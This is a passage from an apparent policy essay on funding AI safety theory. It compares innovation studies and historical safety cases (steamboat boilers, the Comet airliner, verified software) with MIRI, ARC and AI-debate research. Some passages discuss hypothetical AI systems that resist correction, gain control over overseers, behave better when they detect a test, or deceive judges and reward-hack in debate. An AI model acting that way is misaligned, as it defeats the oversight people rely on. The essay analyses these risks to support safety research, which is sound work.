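*The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, the later published version, states the result about papers more cautiously. It finds that firms, on average, show little direct response to papers around the time they are published, but that the response is stronger in the life sciences and among firms near the technological frontier. This design could easily miss a slow effect of the kind TRACES described. The sample also leaves out unlisted start-ups, which may be quicker to pick up new ideas. The stronger response in the life sciences helps to reconcile the study with the NIH results,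 and the 2023 paper warns against generalising from medicine to other industries.

A government also couldn't stop funding research and still train researchers, because PhD students learn to do research by doing it. Hindsight only partly supports this argument. It credited the established science that engineers learn as undergraduates, not training in research, so the only finding the two studies share is that people carry science into industry.

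AI companies may be better than most at using outside research. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) finds that patents now draw less on novel science, and that this decline has accompanied large firms' withdrawal from doing their own research. In AI, by contrast, companies did more research, at least for a time. The 2023 paper cites figures showing that their share of papers at a leading machine-learning conference rose from 10 per cent in 2004 to 30 per cent in 2016. Firms that do this much research have people who can understand other researchers' results.

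### How long does research take to reach use?

The studies also measured delays, but they started and stopped the clock at different points.

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | Highly applied research | It becomes a working part of a larger system | Often 5 to 10 years |
| Hindsight | Basic research on an assigned problem | It appears in the development of a system | About 9 years |
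| Hindsight | Undirected basic research | It appears in the development of a system | 20 years or more for some events |
| TRACES | Peak of nonmission research | The innovation | 20 to 30 years |
| Azoulay and colleagues | NIH grant awarded in 1980–1985 | A patent cites the resulting research | 20% of grants within 10 years |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Any NIH grant | A patent on an approved drug cites the resulting research | Under 5% of grants within 20 years |

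The first four rows cover only research that somebody eventually used, so a funder cannot use them to decide how long to wait before giving up on a project. Hindsight also understates delays, because it ignored everything before 1945 and stopped in the 1960s, so it could not record a delay of 40 years. The NIH figures do include failures, and differ widely by field. About 15 years after funding, patents had cited research from over 60 per cent of grants in allergy and infectious disease, but only 20 per cent in mental health.

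Delays can also shrink. For NIH grants awarded between 1991 and 1995, the share that a patent would cite within ten years was on track to reach almost 40 per cent, double the figure for the early 1980s. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that NIH efforts to move findings into practice may have worked, or that firms and universities may have begun patenting at an earlier stage, which would not have brought patients anything sooner.

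### What carries over to AI safety

Tracing studies start from successes, so they can't show what share of projects succeed. Suppose a study traced ten good AI safeguards and found that nine came from engineering and one from theory. If funders had paid for 900 engineering projects and only ten theoretical ones, theory would still have succeeded ten times as often per project. Hindsight's comparison of universities, companies and military laboratories is more useful than its headline percentages because it compared the number of events from each type of institution with the money that type had received.

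Safety research also has successes that these methods would miss. A theorist who proves that a planned safeguard cannot work may stop a company from relying on it, and a company may delay a release because of an institute's test results. Neither leads to a patent or a product, and nobody can trace the absence of an accident back to the research that prevented it. Patent counts also credit research for inventions that make AI systems more capable but no safer. The finding about people therefore needs a qualification when applied to AI safety. Public funding for PhDs in the field may well be a good way to get ideas into companies, but an AI company that hires the graduates can assign them to other work.

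Most of these results are also averages or totals, whereas a government with a fixed budget needs to know what the next grant would add. Hindsight's staff hoped to calculate the value of research per dollar but never managed it. A new weapon typically combined 100 or more advances, each of little consequence alone, and they found no simple way to divide the credit. The NIH study comes much closer to measuring what an extra grant adds, because it estimates the effect of grants that were only just funded. But those grants belong to an old and very large field, in which a typical NIH institute receives 750 applications a year. An extra grant in AI safety might achieve far more, because hardly anyone works on some topics, or far less, if few people are qualified to take the money.

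A funder such as ARIA could copy the NIH method by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejects as well as those it narrowly accepts. It would have to wait for results and could not expect them to be precise. Azoulay and colleagues had data on more than 150,000 grants and could only just distinguish their main estimate from zero, while an AI safety programme may make a few dozen grants.

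## How were earlier technologies made safe?

Patents and products are poor measures of safety research, but some technologies have records of explosions, crashes and successful attacks that can be used instead. Steamboat boiler explosions and Comet airliner crashes killed passengers before anyone fully understood the causes. Software verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets its specification, began as theory, and decades passed before it was used on working machines.

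### Steamboat boilers

In 1824 a boiler exploded on the steamboat *Aetna* in New York harbour, killing 13 people. Members of the House of Representatives discussed banning high-pressure steamboat engines, but they had almost no information about engines or boilers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, and the proposal lapsed. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society of mechanics and inventors, to study why boilers burst. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) says historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research.

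Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, experimented on boilers and blew some up in a quarry. The team disproved the common belief that water in a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. It also found that the more water it injected into a boiler full of very hot steam, the further the pressure fell, contrary to a theory that the water would flash into vapour at enormous pressure. An engineer who believed that theory had a reason not to add water to a boiler that was running dry, which was when it needed more. The team chose these general questions about steam because boats were blowing up, so Stokes could reasonably have called the work use-inspired basic research.

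Congress passed a law in 1838, after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. The law required an inspection every six months but set no criteria, and an inspector's only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. An AI start-up would likewise be unable to pay full damages if it caused a catastrophe that cost more than its assets.

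A second law, in 1852, created a federal inspection service. Its inspectors tested each boiler every year with water at one and a half times the working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and could order changes to a boat at any time. Owners had to supply their boilers with enough water and fit safety valves, one of them in a locked case to prevent tampering.

The historian John G. Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), presented these events as the failure of an unregulated industry, followed by increasingly enlightened regulation. Langlois and colleagues dispute that the industry failed. They calculate that explosions on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and its tributaries, fell from about 80 per billion person-miles travelled by passengers and crews in 1825 to about 10 in 1850. The yearly number of explosions still rose from 4 to 16, because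 the total distance people travelled grew more than 30-fold. A nineteenth-century contributor to Scientific American, who remembered disasters as "constantly on the increase" before 1852, was probably thinking of the yearly number rather than the rate.

Craftsmen produced much of the early improvement in steamboat safety through better machining, stronger boiler heads and clearer water gauges. One of their most important innovations was the "doctor" pump, which kept supplying water to the boiler while the boat was docked. Older pumps ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did, so the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. This is why most explosions happened at or near docks. Engineers knew from experience that low water was dangerous, although they did not know why. Kline and Rosenberg expected most innovation to happen this way, with designers responding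 to faults and using what they already knew.

### Knowledge or enforcement?

Langlois and colleagues also tested whether either law changed the trend. The 1838 law had no detectable effect, but explosions dropped sharply after the 1852 law. In 1853 there were 2.2 explosions per billion person-miles, compared with the 9.5 that the earlier trend predicted. By 1860 the predicted rate had fallen to 3.7, and the actual rate was still 2.2. Over the eight years, these rates imply 47 explosions instead of about 130. The law may not explain the whole drop, since the doctor pump came into wide use in the years just before it.

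Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government's research may have done more for safety than its regulation, but their own results give this little support. The Franklin Institute's report appeared in its journal and in only 500 separate copies, and confusion about the causes of explosions continued for years. In 1849 the Patent Office printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the Institute's work, but Langlois and colleagues found no significant break in the trend in 1848 or 1850. Better knowledge may have contributed gradually to the long decline, but the sudden drop came when inspectors had both a test and the power to impose it. Filling a boiler with water under pressure to see whether it holds requires no theory of steam, so Congress could probably have ordered such tests in 1838.

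Some engineers also ignored the knowledge they were offered. In December 1850 the engineer of the *Knoxville* turned down a pamphlet on boiler explosions, saying he understood his business. The boat blew up at a New Orleans wharf the same day. The story comes from a steamboat captain quoted in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008).

The engineers were sometimes right to resist. Cadwallader Evans, who wrote the pamphlet, had perfected a "safety guard" containing an alloy that melted when the boiler overheated. Bernhardt traces the device directly to government-funded laboratory research. By 1855 the Treasury had installed it on hundreds of steamboats, although it apparently worked badly and chemists were still trying to produce an accurate alloy. Engineers called the guards "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery. Their rebellion ended the device's use by the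 early 1860s. Officials had taken an invention from the laboratory to the boats, much as the linear model describes, without enough correction from the people who had to use it.

In *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson drew on this history to argue that inventors often get ahead of the science behind their inventions, and that accidents increase until science and engineering catch up. Software designers faced a similar problem, because they were building systems with too many interacting parts for anyone to anticipate every state. The steamboat figures complicate her argument, since travel became safer per mile for decades while the theory was still poor. But learning this way took many lives. The estimates that Langlois and colleagues use imply about 240 explosions and 2,500 deaths on the western rivers between 1825 and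 1852.

### The Comet airliner

The Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, became the first jet airliner in passenger service in May 1952. It flew at about twice the height of other airliners, so its cabin had to hold about 50 per cent more pressure than theirs. The cabin was pressurised and depressurised on every flight. Metal that easily bears a load once may break after thousands of repetitions. Engineers had studied this effect, called fatigue, for more than a century, according to the public inquiry's report, *Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955).

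De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin to a higher standard than any country required and tested it at twice its working pressure. The company and the regulator both believed that a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue in service. In 1953, as experts began to worry about fatigue in pressure cabins, de Havilland repeatedly pressurised a test section until the skin cracked at the corner of a window, after about 18,000 cycles. No Comet had yet made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the margin looked ample.

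On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline stopped its Comet services. A committee with members from the airline, de Havilland and the regulator thought fire was the most likely cause, and had engineers modify every part it suspected. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April another Comet crashed near Naples, killing 21.

The government then asked the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, a public laboratory, to investigate the whole problem. Ten days after the second crash, its director, Arnold Hall, decided to test a complete cabin. By early June his staff had a Comet in a specially built tank, with water inside and outside the cabin, and were repeatedly raising and lowering the cabin pressure to imitate flights. They used water because a cabin filled with air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb if it burst, destroying the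 evidence.

The cabin failed after 3,060 flights, 1,230 of them real and the rest simulated. The two lost aircraft had made only 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights, but supposedly identical structures can differ ninefold in how long they last, so fatigue could explain both crashes. Wreckage recovered from the seabed confirmed that fatigue caused the Elba crash. The Navy could not recover enough wreckage from the much deeper water near Naples to settle the cause of the crash there.

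De Havilland's test section had lasted about six times as long as the real cabin, and the inquiry traced this at least partly to an unintended effect of the company's earlier strength tests. Doubling the pressure had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, where the stress was greatest, and this reduced the stress there in every later cycle. The company had also calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the corners, but this was an average over two or three inches of metal. Farnborough's measurements pointed to a peak of about 43,000.

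This case fits the chain-linked model closely. The designers used established methods, tested the result and put it into service. The company and government called in a research laboratory only after modifications failed to prevent a second crash. The researchers did not need a new theory of fatigue, because the idea was already familiar. *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, in Time, reports that the Crown's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, whose hero predicts that an airliner will crash from metal fatigue. The inquiry did not blame de Havilland, but it found that designers could make wider use of existing methods for calculating stress. It also recommended new research on how overloading changes metal, so the failure in service raised a new research question.

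Before the Naples crash, the public laboratory at Farnborough already ran fatigue tests on new civil aircraft whenever it could get them, according to a statement from the laboratory in the archive of Learning on Screen. On the Comet, however, it had studied only fatigue in the wings. After the crash, the regulator announced that manufacturers would have to provide at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests.

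Investigators at Farnborough found the cause within months, but the Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks* puts the investigation and redesign at four years, by which time the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 dominated the market.

### Verified software

In the late 1960s the computer scientists Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare worked out how to prove properties of programs. A programmer states what must be true before a piece of code runs and what must be true afterwards, then proves that if the first condition holds, the second will hold once the code has run.

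A program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n using a counter i and a running total r, both starting at zero. At each step it raises i by one and adds the new i to r, and it stops when i = n. The proof that it works relies on a statement that stays true after every step, r = i(i + 1)/2. It holds at the start because both sides are zero. If it holds before a step, the new total is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so it also holds afterwards. When the program stops, i = n, so the total is n(n + 1)/2. This proves the total correct for every n, whereas testing would check only the values somebody tried.

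According to Cook (2018), in *Software quality*, many people believed by the 1980s that programs could not get much bigger without such proofs. They were wrong, and Hoare set out to explain why in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996). He credited methods from other branches of engineering: careful design reviews, well-chosen tests, and the steady removal of errors from products already in wide use. In a passage that the computer scientist John Regehr quotes, Hoare judged the problem of program correctness "far less serious than predicted". About 20 years later, Cook returned to Hoare's question and found that systems had grown far larger while formal methods, as these mathematical techniques are called, were still uncommon.

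Most of the improvement in software came from engineers who did not prove their programs correct, which fits poorly with the linear model. Hoare did give theory some indirect credit, for providing the concepts behind good programming practice. Such influence is hard to measure, as is the influence of Newton's laws on the weapons designers studied in Project Hindsight.

Using proof directly made more sense for small programs on which everything else depends. A kernel is the core of an operating system, and a single fault in it can compromise the whole machine. Klein notes in *Correct OS kernel?* that researchers had been trying to verify operating systems since the 1970s. In 2009 Klein, Andronick and colleagues, most of them at NICTA, a publicly funded Australian research centre, proved that the C code of a kernel called seL4 always follows its specification. They designed the kernel with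 the proof in mind and assumed that the hardware, assembly code and compiler (which translates C into machine instructions) worked correctly.

The proof for the seL4 kernel ran to 200,000 lines and covered 7,500 lines of C code, according to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4. People wrote the proof by hand and a computer checked it. Designing, programming and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, or one person-year for every 300 lines of verified code. A contributor to the Secure Coding mailing list doubted at the time that many organisations would consider this cost-effective. The group has since extended the proof to the binary code that the machine runs and to high-level security properties, according to its *L4.Verified*.

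A proof about code does not by itself show that a vehicle can survive an attack, so DARPA, the American military's advanced research agency, had professional hackers attack the vehicles in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). At the start, the hackers took remote control of the vehicles. Researchers then used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code on a hobbyist's quadcopter, according to DARPA (2025). Fisher, the programme's founder, explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter and Boeing's engineers applied them to an uncrewed helicopter called Little Bird. Cofer (2018) reports that one project gave the hackers all its design documents and source code. By the end, DARPA was confident enough to let the hackers attack the helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board, and they failed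 to take it over.

In one flight test of the helicopter, rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe flight, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019). Gernot Heiser (2021) of the seL4 team reported that nobody broke into the quadcopter when DARPA took it to DEF CON, a hackers' convention, in 2021. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the new systems were more secure, but it cannot separate the effect of proof from the effect of rewriting most of the code with security in mind.

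Usability remained a problem after HACMS. A later DARPA programme built formal methods into the design tools that systems engineers use and applied them to a military helicopter's mission computer, according to the talk *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (2022). Li (2026), writing about another DARPA programme, PROVERS, repeats familiar complaints that academic tools lack professional maintenance, are hard to learn and fit badly into industrial design, and adds that their documentation and terminology are inconsistent. These complaints are mostly about the tools rather than the theory, which dates back almost 60 years to Floyd and Hoare's first papers.

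| | Steamboat boilers | Comet | Verified software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | About 240 explosions on the western rivers, 1825–1852 | Two crashes in 1954, with 56 deaths | Faults that let attackers take over a machine |
| Knowledge beforehand | Low water was dangerous, for unclear reasons | Metals suffer fatigue, but nobody knew the peak stress at the Comet's windows | Proof methods that worked on small programs |
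| Who paid for the research | US Treasury | British government, with help from de Havilland | Australian and US governments |
| Main finding | Popular theories of explosions were wrong | The cabin could fail after about 3,000 flights | Proof can work for a whole kernel and help to contain attacks |
| Time to a remedy | 22 years from the *Helen McGregor* to the 1852 law | About 4 years | About 40 years from theory to seL4 |
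| Model it supports | Chain-linked for most improvements, use-inspired for the experiments | Chain-linked | Linear in its order of events, though most software became reliable without proof |

### Can AI developers afford to learn from failure?

People who favour theory can object that boiler and aircraft failures were small enough for engineers to learn from them and try again. A steamboat explosion killed about ten people on average, and other engineers could then build a better boiler. The most serious AI failures that researchers fear may allow no second attempt. If an AI system gained lasting control over the people who were supposed to correct it, developers could no longer rely on the trial and error that improved steamboats, or on Hoare's practice of removing errors from products already in use.

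Supporters of safety engineering can reply that AI systems also fail often in small ways, and engineers can learn from those failures. The disagreement is largely about whether small failures have the same causes as catastrophic ones. If they do, fixing everyday faults also reduces the risk of catastrophe. But if a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction, a good safety record is weak evidence that it is safe, as it was for the Comet airliner that broke up near Elba after completing 1,290 pressurised flights.

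Engineers can also cause failures deliberately where they do little harm. Bache's team burst boilers in a quarry and Hall's burst a cabin in a tank, and both learned about fatal accidents without killing anyone. This works only if what they test behaves like what people will use. De Havilland's overstretched cabin section did not, and an AI model that behaved better when it detected a test would be misleading in a similar way.

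The software history is also a limited guide to AI. The seL4 team could write down exactly what a kernel should do, and it designed the code to make the proof easier. Nobody has specified as exactly what it means for an AI system to avoid harming people, and a large model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training. ARIA's work on mathematical assurance has to deal with both problems.

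HACMS suggests a partial solution to these difficulties, because its researchers did not have to verify every component. The helicopter stayed safe even with hostile camera software on board. Developers might similarly confine an unverified AI model within verified software that limits what it can do. This would be less reliable for a model that gives advice, since it could do harm through the answers it is supposed to give.

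If society cannot tolerate a single failure, it needs strong evidence of safety before a system is used, a problem that reactor safety researchers also faced. Such evidence can come from experiments as well as theory, so this need alone does not show that theory should get the money. A government could also limit or delay the system's use until the evidence is good enough. Finishing the research in time would not be sufficient, since Congress did not require boilers to pass a pressure test until 16 years after Bache's team completed its experiments.

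## Should governments fund theoretical alignment work?

Theorists who want public money usually begin with the failure that allows no second attempt. If nobody can learn from it afterwards, developers need to understand very capable AI before they build it. The case for funding theory has four premises:

1. Safe design of very capable AI needs principles that nobody yet knows.
2. Testing current systems will not reveal those principles.
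3. AI companies will not pay for the search.
4. Public money can speed it up.

The case also assumes that AI developers will use the principles once theorists find them, which its defenders seldom argue for.

Nate Soares, then head of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defended this approach in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). He called extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient" and cited a 2002 experiment in which the researchers Bird and Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead of the capacitors that human engineers would have used, one design used its circuit tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Testing the program only on simulated circuit boards, without radio waves, would not have revealed this possibility.

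Soares chose research problems by asking what would remain unsolved "even if the challenge were far simpler". With unlimited computing power, a programmer could write a perfect chess program by having it search every possible game, but nobody could write a program that reliably fills the world with diamond. The program would have to identify diamond in its own model of the world, and keep identifying it after learning that atoms are made of smaller things. Rewarding the program for a high score would not help, because the surest way to get one may be to tamper with the scoring. Soares thought such problems showed where basic concepts were missing.

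*Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* presents a newer version of the argument. Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI and now at Resolution, an alignment research non-profit, thinks the companies' plans might work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. While models are less capable than people, people can usually recognise and correct bad work. After that, models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors.

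Only part of this case depends on the linear model. The claim that principles must come before design follows the linear order, but Soares applied it to machines smarter than people and accepted that trial and error had produced many useful AI applications. Someone who thinks most technologies begin with tinkering could still make an exception for such machines. The claim about testing concerns what experiments can reveal, and the claim about companies is an economic argument from Nelson and Arrow, so both could be true even if the linear model were false everywhere else. The case depends most on the linear model in its unstated assumption that theorems will turn into safeguards. Soares does not mention the model, so this is a reconstruction of his reasoning.

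### Did theory come before practice?

Soares argued from history that theorists can do useful work decades before a technology exists. His best example is Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out in 1936 what machines can compute, about a decade before engineers built general-purpose electronic computers. But Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s without any such theory.

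Soares's other examples are weaker. He credits Claude Shannon with explaining in 1950 how a computer could play perfect chess, 46 years before the program Deep Blue. But computers already existed in 1950, and Shannon spent much of his paper on practical shortcuts because a perfect search would take far too long. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory its modern foundations in 1933, but insurers had used probabilities to price life policies since the eighteenth century.

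Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, drew the opposite lesson from history. In 2017 the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy, because its methods worked but few people understood why. LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that devices had "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", citing the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. He thought this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only after they become important in practice. He added that machine-learning researchers had mistakenly neglected neural networks for over ten years, partly because they could prove more about other methods.

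Soares and LeCun both cite the computer, and both are right, because they mean different theories. The same is true of LeCun's other examples.

| Technology | Some theory that came before it | Some theory that came after it |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope (1608) | Ibn al-Haytham's optics (11th century) | Kepler's explanation of the telescope (1611) |
| Steam engine (1712) | Experiments on air pressure and vacuum (1640s and 1650s) | Carnot's work on heat engines (1824) |
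| Radio (1890s) | Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism (1860s) | Shannon's information theory (1948) |
| Aeroplane (1903) | Cayley's analysis of lift and drag (1809–1810) | Prandtl's wing theory (1918) |
| Electronic computer (1940s) | Turing and Church on computation (1936) | Most of computer science |

The answer depends on what one counts, as it did with Hindsight and TRACES, and a list of successes cannot show how often useful theory comes first.

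LeCun applies the same history to safety. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that airliners became extremely safe through decades of fine-tuning and careful engineering. TIME's editors added that thousands of passengers died in the process. LeCun accepts such harm as normal. In a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he writes that getting AI safety slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, "but will not wipe out humanity". Theorists deny that humanity's survival is assured in this way, and the history of jet engines cannot settle the disagreement.

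LeCun is also less hostile to theory than his history suggests. He told TIME that developers could make AI safe by building in objectives that the system cannot violate. Somebody would have to specify those objectives, which is close to the problem that Soares thought nobody could solve even for a goal as simple as making diamond. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes advanced AI as "still a scientific question" that needs several conceptual breakthroughs.

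One reply to LeCun comes from Gilbert, a critic quoted in VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, who says that earlier engineers relied on natural science they already understood. This is true of dams but not of early steam engines. Cryptography is a better comparison. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) likens the field before the work of Shannon and of Diffie and Hellman to alchemy. The designer of a code faces an intelligent opponent, so surviving every attack the designer has thought of proves little. Modern cryptographers define what an attacker can do and often prove that breaking a code would require solving a particular mathematical problem, although they usually have to assume that the problem is hard. An AI system looking for ways around its safeguards would also be an intelligent opponent, unlike a steam engine.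 But alignment researchers have no definition of a misaligned AI as precise as cryptographers' definition of a broken code.

Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, asked more modestly for "simple experiments and simple theorems" that would help people understand the methods they already used. He said mathematics for its own sake would not help. A government could fund the kind of theory he wanted without accepting any of Soares's claims about future machines.

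### Agent foundations

MIRI's main programme, agent foundations, studies how an ideal reasoner should think and act. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* includes decision theory, realistic models of the world and logical uncertainty among the programme's topics. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that follow from what one already knows. For example, the trillionth digit of pi is either odd or even, but someone with no time to calculate it should treat the two as equally likely. Standard probability theory does not cover this, because it assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

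MIRI (2016) announced logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements by treating beliefs as prices in a market. A contract pays $1 if a statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that an algorithm can set these prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices therefore converge over time and reflect many mathematical patterns long before anyone proves them. The algorithm is far too slow to run in practice, and there is no sign that an AI company has used it.

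By the time of the announcement, half of MIRI's research team had already started a separate agenda about machine learning. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described further new directions that approached the same confusions "with software and experimentation". By 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Garrabrant and others continue the programme at Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that slowing AI development is generally a higher priority than technical safety research.

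Agent foundations has had more influence through its concepts than its theorems. It did much to define the problem of corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it), which company researchers now discuss. Hoare credited theory with a similar indirect influence on programmers. Stronger evidence of its practical value would be a failure that the field predicted, ordinary tests missed, and a developer then prevented by changing a design.

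### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, studies how to predict what a computation will do without running it many times. Suppose a mathematician wants to know what share of the whole numbers below a billion have an even number of prime factors. She could factor a random sample and count. She could also start with an estimate of one half, because there is no obvious reason for even or odd to be more common, and adjust it if she finds a reason. The second method is a heuristic argument, which treats things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

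ARC hopes to use such arguments to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. If a model does so once in a billion conversations, testers who run a million conversations have a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. An estimate based on the model's internal workings would not require anyone to observe a failure first.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved that this can work for one simple kind of neural network. Their method starts with statistics of the inputs, such as averages and variances, and calculates how each layer changes them. For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. The fastest version of the new method takes time proportional to n/ε², if ε is no larger than roughly 1/n. In experiments on networks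 with 256 neurons per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

These networks had random weights and had learned nothing. Training gives a network structure that a useful estimate would have to take into account. Mike Winer, an ARC researcher, admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the team does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to do this. He says good simple examples would be a major success and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also spent little time on realistic inputs, or on what a model should be aligned to. A critic in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* could not see how the method would reliably explain a model's scheming without also explaining countless irrelevant details. Someone at ARC replied in 2026 that the team now had much clearer answers.

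Nobody has used heuristic arguments to make a deployed model safer. The decisive test would be to predict how a trained model will behave in unfamiliar conditions, then confirm the prediction by experiment, in a case where sampling with the same amount of compute would have missed the problem. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. Few theorists have given funders such clear forecasts to judge them by.

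### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, each attacking the weakest step in the other's case, until the dispute comes down to a point simple enough for a person to judge. Irving and his colleagues proved that a judge with limited time could in principle settle much harder questions this way than alone, but the proof assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

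Early experiments showed that a dishonest debater could split an easy question into parts so difficult that an honest opponent couldn't find the false one, even if both knew it existed. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved that honest debaters with realistic computing power could win, but only if they wrote out a complete argument that a person could check. This requirement removed much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

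*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of debate between AIs. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability. The prover must then say which probability is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. If neither can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so a confusing argument no longer helps a dishonest prover. On average, an honest estimator beats a dishonest prover using a comparable amount of computation. But the rules also reject some correct arguments that would fail if the probabilities changed slightly.

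*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) extended this from an average over many questions to every individual question. Suppose an AI claims that 60 of 90 papers support a conclusion, and so that most do. If the conclusion lacks majority support, at most 45 papers support it, so at least 15 of the 60 are false examples. An opponent who picks one of the 60 at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing the lie, and ten independent picks raise this to about 94 per cent. But if the AI claims that just 46 papers support the conclusion, a single false example could reverse the result. The opponent can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and win.

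Li and colleagues also proved that no set of rules can do fundamentally better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Further progress therefore needs a more detailed account of how people judge, which is useful for a funder to know before paying for more research that takes the black-box approach.

Debate has come closer to practical use than the other two programmes, but the evidence is mixed. The result stated in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is a serious problem if developers use weaker AI models as judges because people are too slow and expensive. More encouragingly, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that models trained by debate were less likely to learn tricks that fooled an AI judge. But the researchers limited arguments to 150 words,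 and they think debaters will probably learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them. Li and colleagues note that developers have already used a similar method at large scale to train mathematical reasoning, with one model criticising a proof and another criticising the criticism. This use is for making AI more capable, and it doesn't show that the theorems were necessary.

Debate would have proved useful for safety if a company used it to train a frontier model and outside testers found fewer hidden errors than after ordinary training. The theory would deserve part of the credit if its conditions also predicted which tasks debate would handle well. The programme's history doesn't fit the linear model neatly, since experiments exposed the flaw that later theorists set out to fix.

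### Who already pays for theory?

Work on debate also weakens the claim that companies won't fund theory. Irving, Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI when they proposed the method, and Brown-Cohen and Piliouras work at Google DeepMind. Companies seem more willing to pay for theory that might become a training method than for a general account of ideal reasoning. Even so, Resolution argues that safety research at the companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. OpenAI has also said that some alignment work suits outsiders.

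A government would also have to check whether philanthropists would pay for the same work. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, and Resolution wants to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million.

Money may not be the main constraint either. Resolution says a shortage of experienced researchers limits how much funding the field can use, and admits that its own recruitment could make the shortage worse. A government could instead fund mathematicians and computer scientists from neighbouring fields. Winer says ARC could give separate problems to academics who already understand different kinds of computation. Such people have already helped research on debate. Three university researchers found and corrected an error in the main theorem of the first version of the 2025 paper, and later became co-authors.

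Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, proposes that 11 governments contribute 1 per cent of their research budgets to alignment. He estimates that this would raise global spending almost tenfold, from less than $400 million a year. But his figures include control and protection against misuse, so they support spending on safety research in general, not on theory in particular.

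### Judging work that nobody has used

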